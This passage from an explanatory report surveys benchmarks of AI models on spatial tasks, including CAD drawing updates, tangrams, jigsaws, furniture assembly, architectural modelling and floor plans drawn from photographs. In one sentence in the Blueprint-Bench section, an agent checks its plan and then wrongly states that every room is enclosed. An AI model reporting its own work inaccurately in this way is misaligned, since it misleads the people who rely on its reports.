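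The models were better at choosing a plan from photographs (58.78% on average) than a photograph from plans (44.14%), while people scored about 35% on both. Parikh and García del Castillo y López suggest that models can check a given plan against photographs more easily than they can work out what a plan would look like when built. The wrong options may also explain part of the difference. The researchers chose them by using a version of CLIP to find images similar to the correct answer. CLIP captures layout poorly, so it may have picked photographs that are hard to tell apart but plans with clearly different layouts. Either way, choosing among four finished plans is much easier than drawing a plan from photographs.

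### What each line is for, and what follows from a change

Engineers keep their drawings as CAD (computer-aided design) files, in which every line belongs to a named layer, such as outlines, reinforcing bars or dimensions. Layers let an engineer select or change all the reinforcing bars at once. A printed drawing doesn't show the layers, so to rebuild the file from a print, a model has to decide what each line depicts, using clues such as line thickness and dashes.

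Zheng and colleagues had models rebuild 232 printed pages as CAD files, using nine layers, and compared the results with the designers' files. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5 out of 100 for line placement, but only 62% of the points it placed correctly were on the right layer. On one drawing of a bridge pier, its lines matched the original perfectly, but its layer score was 12. Such a file prints correctly but is awkward to edit, because selecting the reinforcement would miss some bars and pick up other lines.

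Some of these mismatches may be differences of convention. In one run, the model put a small slope-marking triangle on the symbols layer, while the designer had put it on the dimensions layer. But convention can't explain the whole gap, because the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash placed its lines less accurately and still put 86% of the correctly placed ones on the right layer. A script that checked the file for errors, such as lines on layers outside the permitted nine, did not help the GPT-6 models.

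The hardest task was updating a drawing after a design change. If a customer wants the steel plate to be 100 mm wide, with the holes the same distance from the nearest edges as before, the 80 becomes 100 and the 40 becomes 60, while the 15 and the 8 stay the same. A model has to identify which numbers depend on the width and recalculate them.

In 19 tasks of this kind, each model received an existing sheet, the rest of the set and the new parameters, and had to produce the new sheet, which a designer had already drawn. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol removed 82% and 81% of the outdated values, but wrote only 48% and 49% of the new ones correctly. They mostly identified what had to change but often got the new number wrong. In the plate example, a model making this error might replace the 40 with 50.

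One task was to lengthen a steel bar in an abutment cap, the concrete beam on top of the support at the end of a bridge. GPT-6 Astra updated three of the numbered bars correctly. But it kept the beam rectangular when it should have been skewed, which made another bar 7,902 mm long instead of 8,712 mm. It also left a fifth bar unchanged, so every total in the table of steel quantities was wrong.

An unchanged copy of the old sheet would have scored 6.0 points higher on average than GPT-6 Astra's sheets and 8.9 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's. Copying scores well because much of a sheet stays the same after a change, and the score gives no credit for an attempt that ends in a wrong number. GPT-5.6 Sol got a higher page score than both newer models, mainly because it changed less. It wrote only 40% of the new values correctly and left 34% of the outdated ones in place, so on a real project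 part of the bridge would be built to the old dimensions.

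## Fitting given pieces into a shape

The seven pieces of a tangram have fixed sizes, so the solver can only decide where each one goes. Jigsaws, toy bricks and flat-pack furniture pose the same kind of problem. An engineer updating a drawing, by contrast, can redraw any line that no longer fits.

### What has to be right for each piece

Placing a flat piece takes three numbers, two for its position and one for its rotation. The tangram's parallelogram also needs a choice of which side faces up, because no rotation turns it into its mirror image. A solution for all seven tangram pieces therefore consists of 21 numbers and one choice. Placing a shelf panel in three dimensions takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation.

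The same rotation error matters more for some pieces than for others. The square looks the same after a quarter turn and the parallelogram after a half turn, but a triangle only after a full turn. A model that gives 270° instead of 90° still orients the square correctly but puts the triangle upside down.

In a tangram solution, every piece must lie inside the outline and no two pieces may overlap. The pieces have the same total area as the outline, so meeting these two conditions also makes them touch, with no gaps. A jigsaw adds a condition at each joint, where a tab on one piece must fit a matching hollow, called a blank, on the next.

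Furniture also has to go together in a workable order, because one panel can block another from reaching its correct final position. Li (2026) points out in *AssemblyBench* that earlier tests measured only how well the final assembly lined up. *AssemblyBench* runs each predicted assembly in a physics simulation, which also catches parts that get stuck halfway.

### Why errors compound

With independent errors, a model that places each piece correctly with probability p completes a puzzle of n pieces with probability pⁿ.

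| Accuracy per piece | 7 pieces | 16 pieces | 64 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 93% | 85% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Real errors are rarely independent. Placing six tangram pieces correctly makes the seventh easier, because only one hole is left. But a large triangle in the wrong corner takes up space where other pieces should go, which can cause more errors. In a jigsaw where each position takes one piece, there can't be just one error, because a misplaced piece always occupies another piece's position.

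Small errors also accumulate when each piece takes its position from the one before. If each of six joints puts the next piece 1 mm too far right, the seventh piece is 6 mm out. If the first piece in a 300 mm row tilts by 2° and the others line up with it, the far end is about 10 mm out. A person building the row would notice and push it back into place, but a model that writes down all the positions at once doesn't see the result.

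### What a high overlap score can miss

Tests of placement usually report intersection over union. Suppose a square with sides of length 1 belongs in a slot of the same size, and a model places it 0.1 too far to the right. The square and the slot share an area of 0.9 and together cover 1.1, so the score is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. More generally, a shift by a fraction d of the side gives a score of (1 − d)/(1 + d). The puzzle is unsolved despite the seemingly good score of 0.82, because the square overlaps the piece on its right and leaves a gap on its left.

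The score penalises rotation even less. A square turned by 45° about its centre, the worst possible rotation for a square, still scores 0.71. A triangle turned upside down about its centre scores 0.5.

Scoring the whole figure at once can miss an entire piece. If a small triangle has an area of 1, the tangram has an area of 16. A model that places six pieces correctly but lays the last small triangle on top of one of them covers 15 of the 16 units and scores about 0.94, even though the figure has a hole. Testers therefore need a separate check for gaps and overlaps, with a stated tolerance, before they can call a puzzle solved.

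### One tangram piece, then two

In February, *TANGRAMSR* (Zong and Tan, 2026) tested six models on placing tangram pieces. Each picture showed the silhouette of one or two pieces. In some versions, the model had to give only the position or only the angle, and the test supplied the other values. In others, the model had to give all the values, except that the test always supplied the sizes when there were two pieces. This table gives the average intersection over union between the shape a model described and the true one.

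| Model | One piece, position | One piece, angle | One piece, everything | Two pieces, positions | Two pieces, angles | Two pieces, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
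| Qwen 3B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the task went from one piece to two, the models' average score for position fell from 0.39 to 0.27, while their average for angle hardly changed, from 0.42 to 0.40. Zong and Tan describe three typical failures with two pieces: the pieces collide, they narrowly miss each other, or a mirrored angle produces a plausible shape that doesn't match the outline.

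The scores for single pieces are suspiciously similar. Five of the six models scored between 0.37 and 0.44 on every version of the task, including one that asked only for the size. When only the size is wrong, the score is the ratio of the two areas, so 0.4 means that the sides of the model's piece were about 1.6 times too long or too short, a very large error for a single shape on an empty canvas. The answer format may be part of the cause. The models had to state sizes and angles relative to a standard template, and a model that misunderstood the template would score badly even if it perceived the piece correctly. Showing a model 15 solved examples raised its score on the medium triangle from 0.65 to 0.795, which fits this explanation.

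Zong and Tan also gave the model feedback. After each attempt, a program gave the model its overlap score and prompted it for a small correction, for up to six rounds. If the score was still below 0.9, the program tried small steps around the best position so far. This raised the score on the medium triangle from 0.65 to 0.932. A square shifted by about 3.5% of its side would get the same score, so the fit was still not exact.

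The improvement is weak evidence of the model's own spatial ability, because the program computed the overlap from the true answer and did some of the searching. A program could get the same feedback from the picture for a single piece, since the silhouette is the answer, but not for seven, because the outline doesn't show which piece goes where. The tests used at most two pieces and no people took them, so they don't show how any model or person would do on a complete tangram under the same scoring.

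### Jigsaws with more and more pieces

In *JigShape*, Li, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) tested models on interlocking jigsaws with 16 to 256 pieces. They cut photographs into grids of pieces with tabs and blanks, numbered the pieces and laid them out in random order in one picture. The model had to give the row and column of every piece. All the pieces were the right way up, so the test doesn't measure how well models handle rotation.

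Earlier jigsaw tests cut pictures into plain rectangles. Two pieces of blue sky may be interchangeable, so a model that swaps them makes an error even though the picture looks the same. The tabs remove this ambiguity, and a conventional puzzle-solving program confirmed that every puzzle has exactly one solution.

This table gives the percentage of pieces in the right place, averaged over 250 puzzles of each size. The last two rows are for small open models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,500 puzzles.

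| Model | 4×4 | 8×8 | 12×12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 6.25 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.65 | 4.37 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.2 with reasoning | 11.97 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.50 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 97.28 | 27.34 | 3.44 |
| Gemma3-12B, fine-tuned | 97.82 | 33.58 | 4.57 |

A useful comparison is a solver that looks only at the pieces' straight edges. A corner piece's two straight edges fix its position, and a border piece's single straight edge fixes its side of the puzzle. If the solver places the remaining pieces at random within their side or the interior, it gets all four corners right, plus on average one piece on each side and one in the interior. That averages nine correct pieces whatever the size of the puzzle, or 56% of a 4×4 puzzle, 14% of an 8×8 puzzle and 6% of a 12×12 puzzle.

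GPT-5.5 does a little better than the border solver on 16 pieces. On 64 pieces it places fewer than three correctly, so it doesn't use the straight edges reliably. The fine-tuned models easily beat the border solver on 64 pieces but do worse than it on 144, where Gemma3-12B places 39.7% of corner pieces and 1.78% of interior pieces correctly.

GPT-5.5 got about 70% of the pieces right in the 4×4 puzzles and completed 26.4% of the puzzles. If its errors were independent, it would have completed only 0.3%. Its errors cluster, and it solves some puzzles outright while getting about 59% of the pieces right in the rest, or nine or ten out of 16. Average accuracy per piece is therefore a poor guide to how often such a model completes a puzzle.

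GPT-5.5 can evidently detect the edges of the pieces, at least when there are few pieces. In its 4×4 solutions, 71% of neighbouring pieces had matching edges, compared with 31% for random arrangements. When Li and colleagues gave it the same photographs cut into rectangles, its accuracy fell from 69.65% to 23.90%. Rectangular cuts remove both the tabs and the straight-edge clue, so this doesn't show how much of the fall comes from each.

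The fine-tuned models fell much further, to 10% and 14%, probably because they had trained only on interlocking pieces and learned to ignore the picture. A person would use the picture to fit rectangular pieces together.

The sharp drop in performance on larger puzzles looks more like a failure to keep track of many pieces than a failure to see them. Each piece takes up about 180 to 200 pixels of the layout's width at every puzzle size, and the tabs are proportionally larger on bigger grids. Yet at 64 pieces, only 42% of the neighbours in GPT-5.5's solutions had matching edges, compared with 39% in random arrangements. Image resizing could still account for some of the drop.

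For the fine-tuned models, the amount of training is another possible cause. They trained on 3,000 puzzles with 16 pieces but only 1,000 with 144, which also need much longer answers. Large jigsaws are solvable, since conventional puzzle programs can solve ones with thousands of pieces. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which did far better on drawings than earlier models.

### Bricks and furniture

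Assembling toy bricks or furniture adds a third dimension and a sequence of steps. In LEGO-Puzzles, a 2025 benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, models must assemble block structures one step at a time, which requires them to plan ahead.

*LEGO Co-builder* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tests naming a part separately from locating it, using pictures from 65 official LEGO manuals. After fine-tuning, the small model InstructBLIP scored 98.16% at naming parts, but the boxes it drew around them overlapped the reference boxes by only 47.20%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to InstructBLIP because the reference boxes originally came from another vision-language model, MiniGPT-v2, and some of them may also be wrong.

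Parts are harder to track in videos because they move and hands cover them. *Flat-Pack Bench* (2026) contains multiple-choice questions about real videos of people assembling furniture. The largest group, 257 questions, involves matching parts between two moments in a scene. Another 87 questions are about whether two parts connect in the finished piece. People answered more than 94% of the benchmark's questions correctly, and the best of about two dozen models reached about 41%, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. The models included GPT-5, and many scored barely better than guessing.

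General-purpose models have also done badly at placing furniture parts. In Wizwand's table of published results, *Structural Furniture Assembly on IKEA All categories*, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 4.8% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2.3%. AssemLM, a system from April 2026, succeeded in 81%, and its position errors were about an eighth of GPT-5.2's. This suggests that current methods can handle the furniture, and that GPT-5.2 lacked the necessary precision or training.

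### Finding a mistake in someone else's assembly

The research organization Epoch AI first tested AI on construction. According to Έθνος's *AI vs IKEA* (2026), its researcher Greg Burnham said staff acted as the AI's robot and followed its building instructions almost to the letter, often with chaotic results. A colleague then suggested having the AI look for mistakes instead.

Epoch AI published the Furniture Assembly Benchmark on 23 September 2026. It consists of 60 photographs of IKEA furniture that people deliberately assembled wrongly, and the model has to find the error by comparing the photograph with the manual, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*. GPT-6 Astra came first with about 80%. The best model in November 2025 scored 28%, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

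A score of 80% on 60 photographs is 48 correct answers, and a repeat with 60 similar photographs could easily come out ten points higher or lower. The improvement since November is far larger than that. GPT-6 Astra was also the fastest model, with a median time of about three minutes, but that is still too slow to help someone while they build.

The model has to match line drawings in a manual to a photograph of the furniture, which smaller models have trouble doing. Liu (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, found that models failed to match diagrams to video even when they did well at matching within one kind of picture, and traces this to the vision encoder. The study covered 19 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters and 29 IKEA products, according to ScienceToStartup. GPT-6 Astra's score suggests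 that the difficulty is not permanent.

Finding a misplaced part can be easier than placing it, partly because the answer is smaller. A model needs to get only one fact right to report that a bracket is upside down, but it needs six numbers to specify the bracket's position and orientation, and six for every part to build the shelf. A model that misjudges a few panels slightly can still notice the upside-down bracket, but the same errors would ruin its own attempt to build the shelf.

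A finished object also gives the model visible evidence to compare with the manual. For example, a panel on backwards may leave an unfinished edge visible or a row of holes on the wrong side. When placing a part, the model doesn't have this evidence yet and has to predict what the result would look like.

As a jigsaw gets larger, the work of checking a solution also grows more slowly than the work of searching for one. A completed 4×4 jigsaw has 24 joints, which a solver can check one at a time, but its 16 pieces can be arranged in about 20 trillion ways. An 8×8 jigsaw has 112 joints and about 10⁸⁹ arrangements. Li and colleagues cite a similar contrast from Jigsaw-Puzzles, a 2025 test with four or nine rectangular pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77% overall but only 30% when it had to write out the order of the pieces itself. Part of that difference comes from guessing, which helps more on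 multiple-choice questions.

This advantage disappears when the mistake is small. Huang and colleagues showed models either a correct step from a LEGO manual or a copy with the newest part moved by at least 5%, and asked whether the step was right. There were three altered copies for every correct picture. The best model, GPT-4o, got an F1 score of 40.54%. F1 combines the share of the model's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct pictures it accepted. Answering "correct" every time would score 40%.

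GPT-4o was slightly more discriminating. Its published error rate implies that it accepted about 58% of the correct pictures and 43% of the altered ones. Anyone relying on it to check their work would still have missed more than two in five misplaced bricks and tried to fix a similar share of correct steps.

GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a bracket the wrong way round is easier to see than a brick a few millimetres out of place. But the LEGO test included correct assemblies, while Epoch AI's photographs all show a mistake. GPT-6 Astra's 80% on those photographs therefore doesn't measure how often it would find fault with a correctly built shelf.

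## Drawing or modelling a whole from its parts

A model that draws a house or designs a building has to make the parts as well as place them, so it can also get their sizes wrong. In a jigsaw or a flat-pack shelf, the parts are ready-made. The model usually writes code that another program turns into a picture or a 3D model. The newest models almost always write code that runs, and most of their remaining errors are in the shapes, sizes and positions of the parts.

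### Two buildings by Palladio

In *Evaluation of Architectural Synthesis Using Generative AI*, Huang and Haridis (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to model the Villa Rotonda and the Palazzo Porto, two buildings by the Renaissance architect Andrea Palladio. The models wrote scripts for OpenSCAD, a program that builds solids from commands such as "make a box of this size" and "move it here".

In each of the first three steps, a model received drawings of one part of the building: a plan, a section, a perspective view and a picture of where the part belongs in the whole. In the fourth step, it received drawings of the whole building and wrote the complete script. From the fifth step on, it received four views of the result and tried to correct the script. The prompts on the project page of *Evaluation of Architectural Synthesis Using Generative AI* included instructions to measure every position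 from a red dot that appeared in all the drawings and to store dimensions in variables.

The Villa Rotonda has the same columned porch, or loggia, on all four sides. GPT-4o modelled the main hall and side hall successfully, but gave the loggias the wrong proportions and orientation. Its assembled building contained all the parts, but in the wrong relation to one another, and later corrections improved some details but not the overall arrangement. Claude put most of the parts in the right place, but not the four components of the entrance, and its assembly had wrong proportions and relations. Huang and Haridis scored GPT-4o's work on this building at 61.56% and Claude's at 73.12%.

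Both models did better on the Palazzo Porto. GPT-4o put the parts in the right positions but got the proportions of the courtyard and the staircase wrong. Claude made every part correctly, and its only notable error in assembling them was misplacing the staircase.

A wrong proportion in one part can cause a wrong relation between two parts. When every part is positioned relative to the same red dot, a hall that is too narrow doesn't reach the loggias, even if the loggias are exactly where the drawings put them.

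The study covers only two buildings and two models from 2024, but later work has found similar errors. Budhiyanto, Harsono and Montiel Escandon (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in 3D Architectural Modeling*, had Claude and ChatGPT make models of buildings in Rhino, a program that architects use. Fewer than 5% of the errors were in code syntax. Most were structural, with outputs that were simplified or incomplete, or that had overlapping parts.

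Claude and ChatGPT each succeeded on 24% of first tries. If every try were independent and had the same 24% chance of success, at least one of three tries would succeed 56% of the time, and at least one of five 75% of the time. The actual figures were 43% and 47% for Claude, and 35% and 40% for ChatGPT. The models evidently fail on some prompts almost every time, which limits how much retrying helps.

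*P3D-Bench* (2026) tested newer models on writing OpenSCAD scripts. Every script by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran. The average intersection over union between the models' solids and the targets, measured by volume, was 0.58 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.44 for Gemini and 0.40 for Claude. A cube shifted by about a quarter of its side from an identical target would also score 0.58. About 57% of the parts GPT-6 Astra made matched a part of the target, and it reproduced about 49% of the target's parts. Wrong shapes and wrong positions both lower the overlap score, so it doesn't show which is the bigger problem.

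### One wrong number in the house

Suppose a model adds a roof to the example house. The top edge of the wall is at y = 160, so the wall and the roof are these two lines of SVG:

```
<rect x="96" y="160" width="320" height="320"/>
<path d="M 96 160 h 320 l -160 -96 z"/>
```

The second line draws the roof. It starts at the wall's upper left corner, goes 320 pixels right, then 160 left and 96 up to the peak, and closes the triangle. If the model writes 130 instead of 160 for the starting point's vertical coordinate, the roof sits 30 pixels above the wall. The file is still valid, the roof still has the right shape, and the filled drawing would have an overlap score of 0.87 with the correct one.

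The mistake is possible because the file gives the height of the wall's top edge twice, once for the wall and once for the roof. A model can avoid this by writing a short program, here in Python, that works out the coordinates and then writes the SVG:

```
left, top, width, height = 96, 160, 320, 320
peak = 96
wall = f'<rect x="{left}" y="{top}" width="{width}" height="{height}"/>'
roof = f'<path d="M {left} {top} h {width} l {-width // 2} {-peak} z"/>'
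door = f'<rect x="{left + 48}" y="{top + height - 96}" width="48" height="96"/>'
```

If the model now sets `top` to 130, the whole house moves up, with the roof still on the wall and the door still at the wall's bottom edge. A wrong value can move or stretch the house but can't separate the roof from the wall. The formulas can still be wrong. Without the minus sign in front of `peak`, the roof would point down into the wall, because y grows downward.

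The parts also have to share variables. Huang and Haridis asked for variables and still got misplaced parts. A script that stores the roof's height in one variable and the wall's in another can leave the same gap between them as a script that uses bare numbers.

Training may also explain some of these errors. According to the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), models that write SVG learn mostly by predicting the next piece of code, without seeing the picture it produces. In the code, a roof at 130 is one wrong number, no worse than many harmless differences, but a viewer would notice it first. *Omni-I2C* (2026), a test of turning images into code, describes an output that had the right text and colours but put the objects in the wrong relation to one another.

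### Attaching parts instead of positioning them

In the computer game Besiege, players build vehicles and catapults from blocks such as beams, wheels, hinges and weights, and the game simulates how they behave. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models design such machines. The game's files list each block with its coordinates and rotation, much like the SVG house. The researchers gave the models a different format, a construction tree, which specifies each new block by the existing block and face it attaches to. Software then calculates the coordinates.

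This prevents floating parts, but a model can still attach a part to the wrong block, choose the wrong face or turn the part the wrong way. Some cars had wheels facing the wrong direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro designed a catapult whose throw failed because the boulder's container was in the wrong place. The catapult worked after the researchers moved the container slightly by hand.

Zhang and colleagues gave other models Gemini's written plans to separate planning from building. The machines these models built looked more like catapults and often performed better, but a gap remained. The information that a catapult needs a lever and a counterweight was not enough for a model to work out which face of which block to put them on.

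The construction tree also allows two blocks to occupy the same space. Models were given the trees of invalid machines and asked which blocks overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41.6% of the overlapping pairs, o3 found 14.3% and Claude Opus 4 found 3.9%. The models lost no points for naming pairs that did not overlap, so these scores may overstate their ability to detect overlaps.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the construction tree works much better than coordinates. This table shows how many of each model's eight catapult designs the software could read, and how many of those were physically possible.

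| Model | Tree: readable | Tree: valid | Coordinates: readable | Coordinates: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| o3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The models produced 26 valid machines with the tree and only nine with coordinates. But three of the models wrote no readable coordinate file, so their placement of parts couldn't be tested in that format. Nine of the ten readable coordinate files described valid machines, a higher share than with the tree. Kimi K2 is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, since its valid catapults averaged 7.18 points with the tree and zero with coordinates. Gemini's average was also higher with the tree (8.49 against 4.96), although its best catapult came from coordinates.

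Zhang and colleagues also tested Codex 5.5, a coding agent newer than these 2025 models, on both cars and catapults. Its cars averaged 48 points after revision, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 30. But its catapults averaged 5.9 points, compared with 15.7 for Gemini's. Its best catapult scored 6.56, and a program that assembled blocks at random, without a language model, produced one that scored 5.69. A car mainly needs a stable base and wheels that face the right way, while a catapult needs several parts to move together at the right moment.

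Engineering software is adopting the same idea. In *ASSEMCAD* (2026), each part has typed connection points, called ports. The software uses the ports being joined to calculate where each part goes, and it rejects connections that make no sense, such as a bolt attached to the teeth of a gear. It also has to check that each port matches the part's actual geometry, because a script may declare a port at a hole it failed to cut. *ArtiCAD* (2026) has the model decide how parts will connect while it is still designing them, so that assembly doesn't rely on the model's spatial reasoning.

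It is not yet clear how accurately these systems place parts. *CAD-from-Code* (2026) points out that *ASSEMCAD*'s evaluation does not directly score the parts' positions or contacts, and that *ArtiCAD* relies on vision-language models to judge its geometry. Such models are weak judges of placement. In *SVGEval* (2026), models rating SVG drawings made larger errors on spatial layout and structure than on appearance or meaning.

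### Letters made of dots and lines made of characters

A simpler test is to have a model draw something that anyone can check at a glance. *LTD-Bench* (2025) has 183 such tasks for text-only language models. In the easiest, the model draws a letter as a grid of ones and zeros. An H in three rows of three is 101, 111, 101, and changing the zero in the top row to a one makes it look more like an A. At the next level, the model writes Python code that draws a letter from curves, without using a font. The hardest tasks ask for objects, such as a cat with pointed ears, long whiskers and round eyes.

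The benchmark also reverses the first two tasks, giving the model a grid or a piece of code and asking it to identify the character. This table shows the percentage of correct answers, and people judged the drawings.

| Model | Draw in dots | Recognize from dots | Draw in code | Recognize from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 69 | 56 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82 | 39 | 67 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 42 | 36 | 44 |
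| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 11 | 17 | 19 |

People with expert knowledge solve nearly all of these tasks, even from the text alone. GPT-4.1-mini drew twice as many letters in dots as it recognized, perhaps partly because many different grids make an acceptable K, while a recognition question has only one right answer. Training on another model's step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's recognition score by 18 points but lowered its drawing score by 3.

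GPT-4.1 also graded the drawings and was more lenient than the human graders, passing 56% of GPT-4o's code-drawn letters when they passed 36%. Only GPT-4.1 graded the object drawings, and it gave its highest average score to GPT-4.1-mini, a model from its own family, so those scores are less reliable.

*PlanarBench* (Nikitin and Kravchenko, 2026) tests whether models can draw diagrams with keyboard characters. The model gets a list of connections, such as A–B, A–C and B–C. It must place each letter once and join the listed pairs with dashes, bars and slashes, without any lines crossing. A program checks the result and gives a full point for a correct drawing with straight lines. Otherwise, the model can earn half a point for workable letter positions and half a point for joining the right letters with bent lines.

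The researchers tested 91 model configurations from 2023 to 2025 on 199 diagrams with two to seven letters. GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest with 159.5 points, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 151 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 144. The number of lines affected the average score much more than the number of letters did.

| Lines to draw | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 74% | 46% | 27% | 8% | 2% |

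The most common error was a missing line, especially at letters with many connections. Nikitin and Kravchenko leave open whether extra lines make the layout itself harder or just add chances for a slip. Their averages allow a rough check. If slips were independent and equally likely for every line, a model's score on eight lines would be the square of its score on four. The average on four lines was 55%, so the average on eight should be at least 30%, but it was 16%.

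Each line seems to become harder to draw as the number of lines grows. Some of the difficulty comes from drawing with typed characters, since slashes allow only a few angles and even a diagram in which four letters all connect to one another is awkward to type. The rest probably arises because a line drawn early can block the only route for a later one.

### Unusual parts in generated images

Image generators produce pixels directly instead of specifying coordinates, but they also have trouble with parts. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has tested them informally since 2022 by requesting unusual objects, and in later rounds he gave ChatGPT three tries at each. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024) reports that in November 2024, when asked for a rabbit with four ears, ChatGPT kept drawing two.

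In July 2025, Davis (2025) repeated 17 earlier requests. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of them in November and now failed on only four. It drew the rabbit correctly on the first attempt, but it failed on a new request for a bicycle with both pedals visible. The first bicycle it drew would have been impossible to pedal, and a later one showed only one pedal. These are a few requests judged by one person, and image generators have changed since then.

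### From photographs of rooms to a floor plan

Drawing a floor plan of an apartment from photographs combines several of these difficulties. The model has to identify the rooms, estimate their sizes, work out which ones connect, and draw them in one consistent layout. In September 2025, Petersson, Backlund and colleagues gave models this task in *Blueprint-Bench*, using 50 apartments with about 20 photographs each. Language models drew the plans in SVG. Walls had to be black and doors green, and each room had to be fully enclosed, with a red dot in the middle, so that a program could read the plan.

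The program finds the rooms, numbers them from largest to smallest and records which rooms share a door. It then compares these connections with those in the real plan. Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections found in both plans divided by the number found in either. Another 20% depends on how many doors each room has, 10% on how densely the rooms connect, 10% on the number of rooms, 5% on the number of doors and 5% on the doors' orientation.

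Numbering the rooms by size makes the score very sensitive to size errors. Suppose an apartment has, from largest to smallest, a living room (1), a bedroom (2), a kitchen (3), a hall (4) and a bathroom (5). The hall has doors to the living room, the bedroom and the bathroom, and the kitchen has a door to the living room. The connections are 1–4, 2–4, 4–5 and 1–3.

Suppose someone draws every door correctly but makes the kitchen slightly larger than the bedroom. Those two rooms swap numbers, and the connections become 1–4, 3–4, 4–5 and 1–2. Only two of the six distinct connections across the two plans appear in both, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.33. Everything else matches, so the total score is 0.67, even though every door is correct.

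In 2025 most models' floor plans were no better than a baseline of plans that models had drawn without seeing any photographs. Those of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and Grok-4 were slightly better. Letting models work as agents, which can look at the photographs repeatedly and revise their drawings, hardly helped. GPT-5 never looked at its plan before submitting it. Claude 4 Opus checked its plan and corrected it, but then wrongly stated that every room was enclosed.

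People did much better on a subset of 12 apartments. Every plan they drew had the right connections, and they lost points mainly for getting the order of room sizes wrong. Petersson and colleagues therefore suspected that the human lead would be much larger under a different scoring method.

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, tests only agents. Each agent works through the 50 apartments in order and can keep notes from one to the next, so it can learn what typical apartments look like. The score uses the same weights as before but is rescaled so that 0 is the random baseline and 1 is a perfect plan. These are some of the scores in late October 2026.

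| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| Human baseline | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.145 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.000 |

GPT-5.5 was among the best models when the benchmark came out, so the top score rose by more than half in about five months. According to Andon Labs, all the models at release were about 90% right on the number of rooms, but the weaker ones made mistakes about which rooms connect.

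The tie with people is hard to interpret. The human score comes from 12 apartments and the models' scores from all 50, and the 12 may be easier or harder than the rest. Equal totals can also come from different errors. If the human plans are the same as in 2025, or similar, people lost their points on room sizes while getting the connections right. Gemini 4 Carbon could reach the same total by judging sizes better and getting some doors wrong, which would make its plan less useful for finding your way around the apartment.

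The score also leaves out much of what makes a plan useful. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page notes that the score does not measure how far the drawings overlap and ignores rotation and reflection. A plan with left and right swapped throughout can therefore get full marks, as can one with the correct doors but badly misshapen rooms. Gemini 4 Carbon has caught up with people on this score, which mostly measures which rooms connect. That is a large advance on 2025, when most models did no better than drawing without the photographs, but it doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Carbon can draw a plan to scale.

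## Testing whether spatial information is lost before the answer

If a model puts a door in the wrong wall of a floor plan, the mistake may have begun in the encoder, the connector or the language model, and four tests can help tell which. Restating the problem in words and removing the picture require only the model's answers, so anyone can run these two tests on a commercial model. Probing the encoder requires access to the model's internal activations. Replacing the encoder requires training a new model, so that test comes last.

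In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) use a similar sequence of tests for factual questions about photographs, such as where a pictured insect is native to. They first check whether the model recognizes the insect. If it does but still answers wrongly, they ask again with the insect named in the question. Because one error can have several sources, they treat each outcome only as a description of the model's behavior on those tests. The same caution applies to the spatial tests.

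### The same problem in words

In *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (2024), Wang, Ming and colleagues gave models the same puzzles as pictures and as text. One puzzle is a five-by-five grid of animals, with questions such as how many cells contain a rabbit. The text version lists the animals row by row, starting with "elephant | cat | giraffe | elephant | cat". Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

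The language model Mistral-7B scored 62.1% using the text, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a vision-language model built on it, scored 47.1% using the picture. The researchers also gave the vision-language model the text together with different pictures.

| What LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B received | Correct answers |
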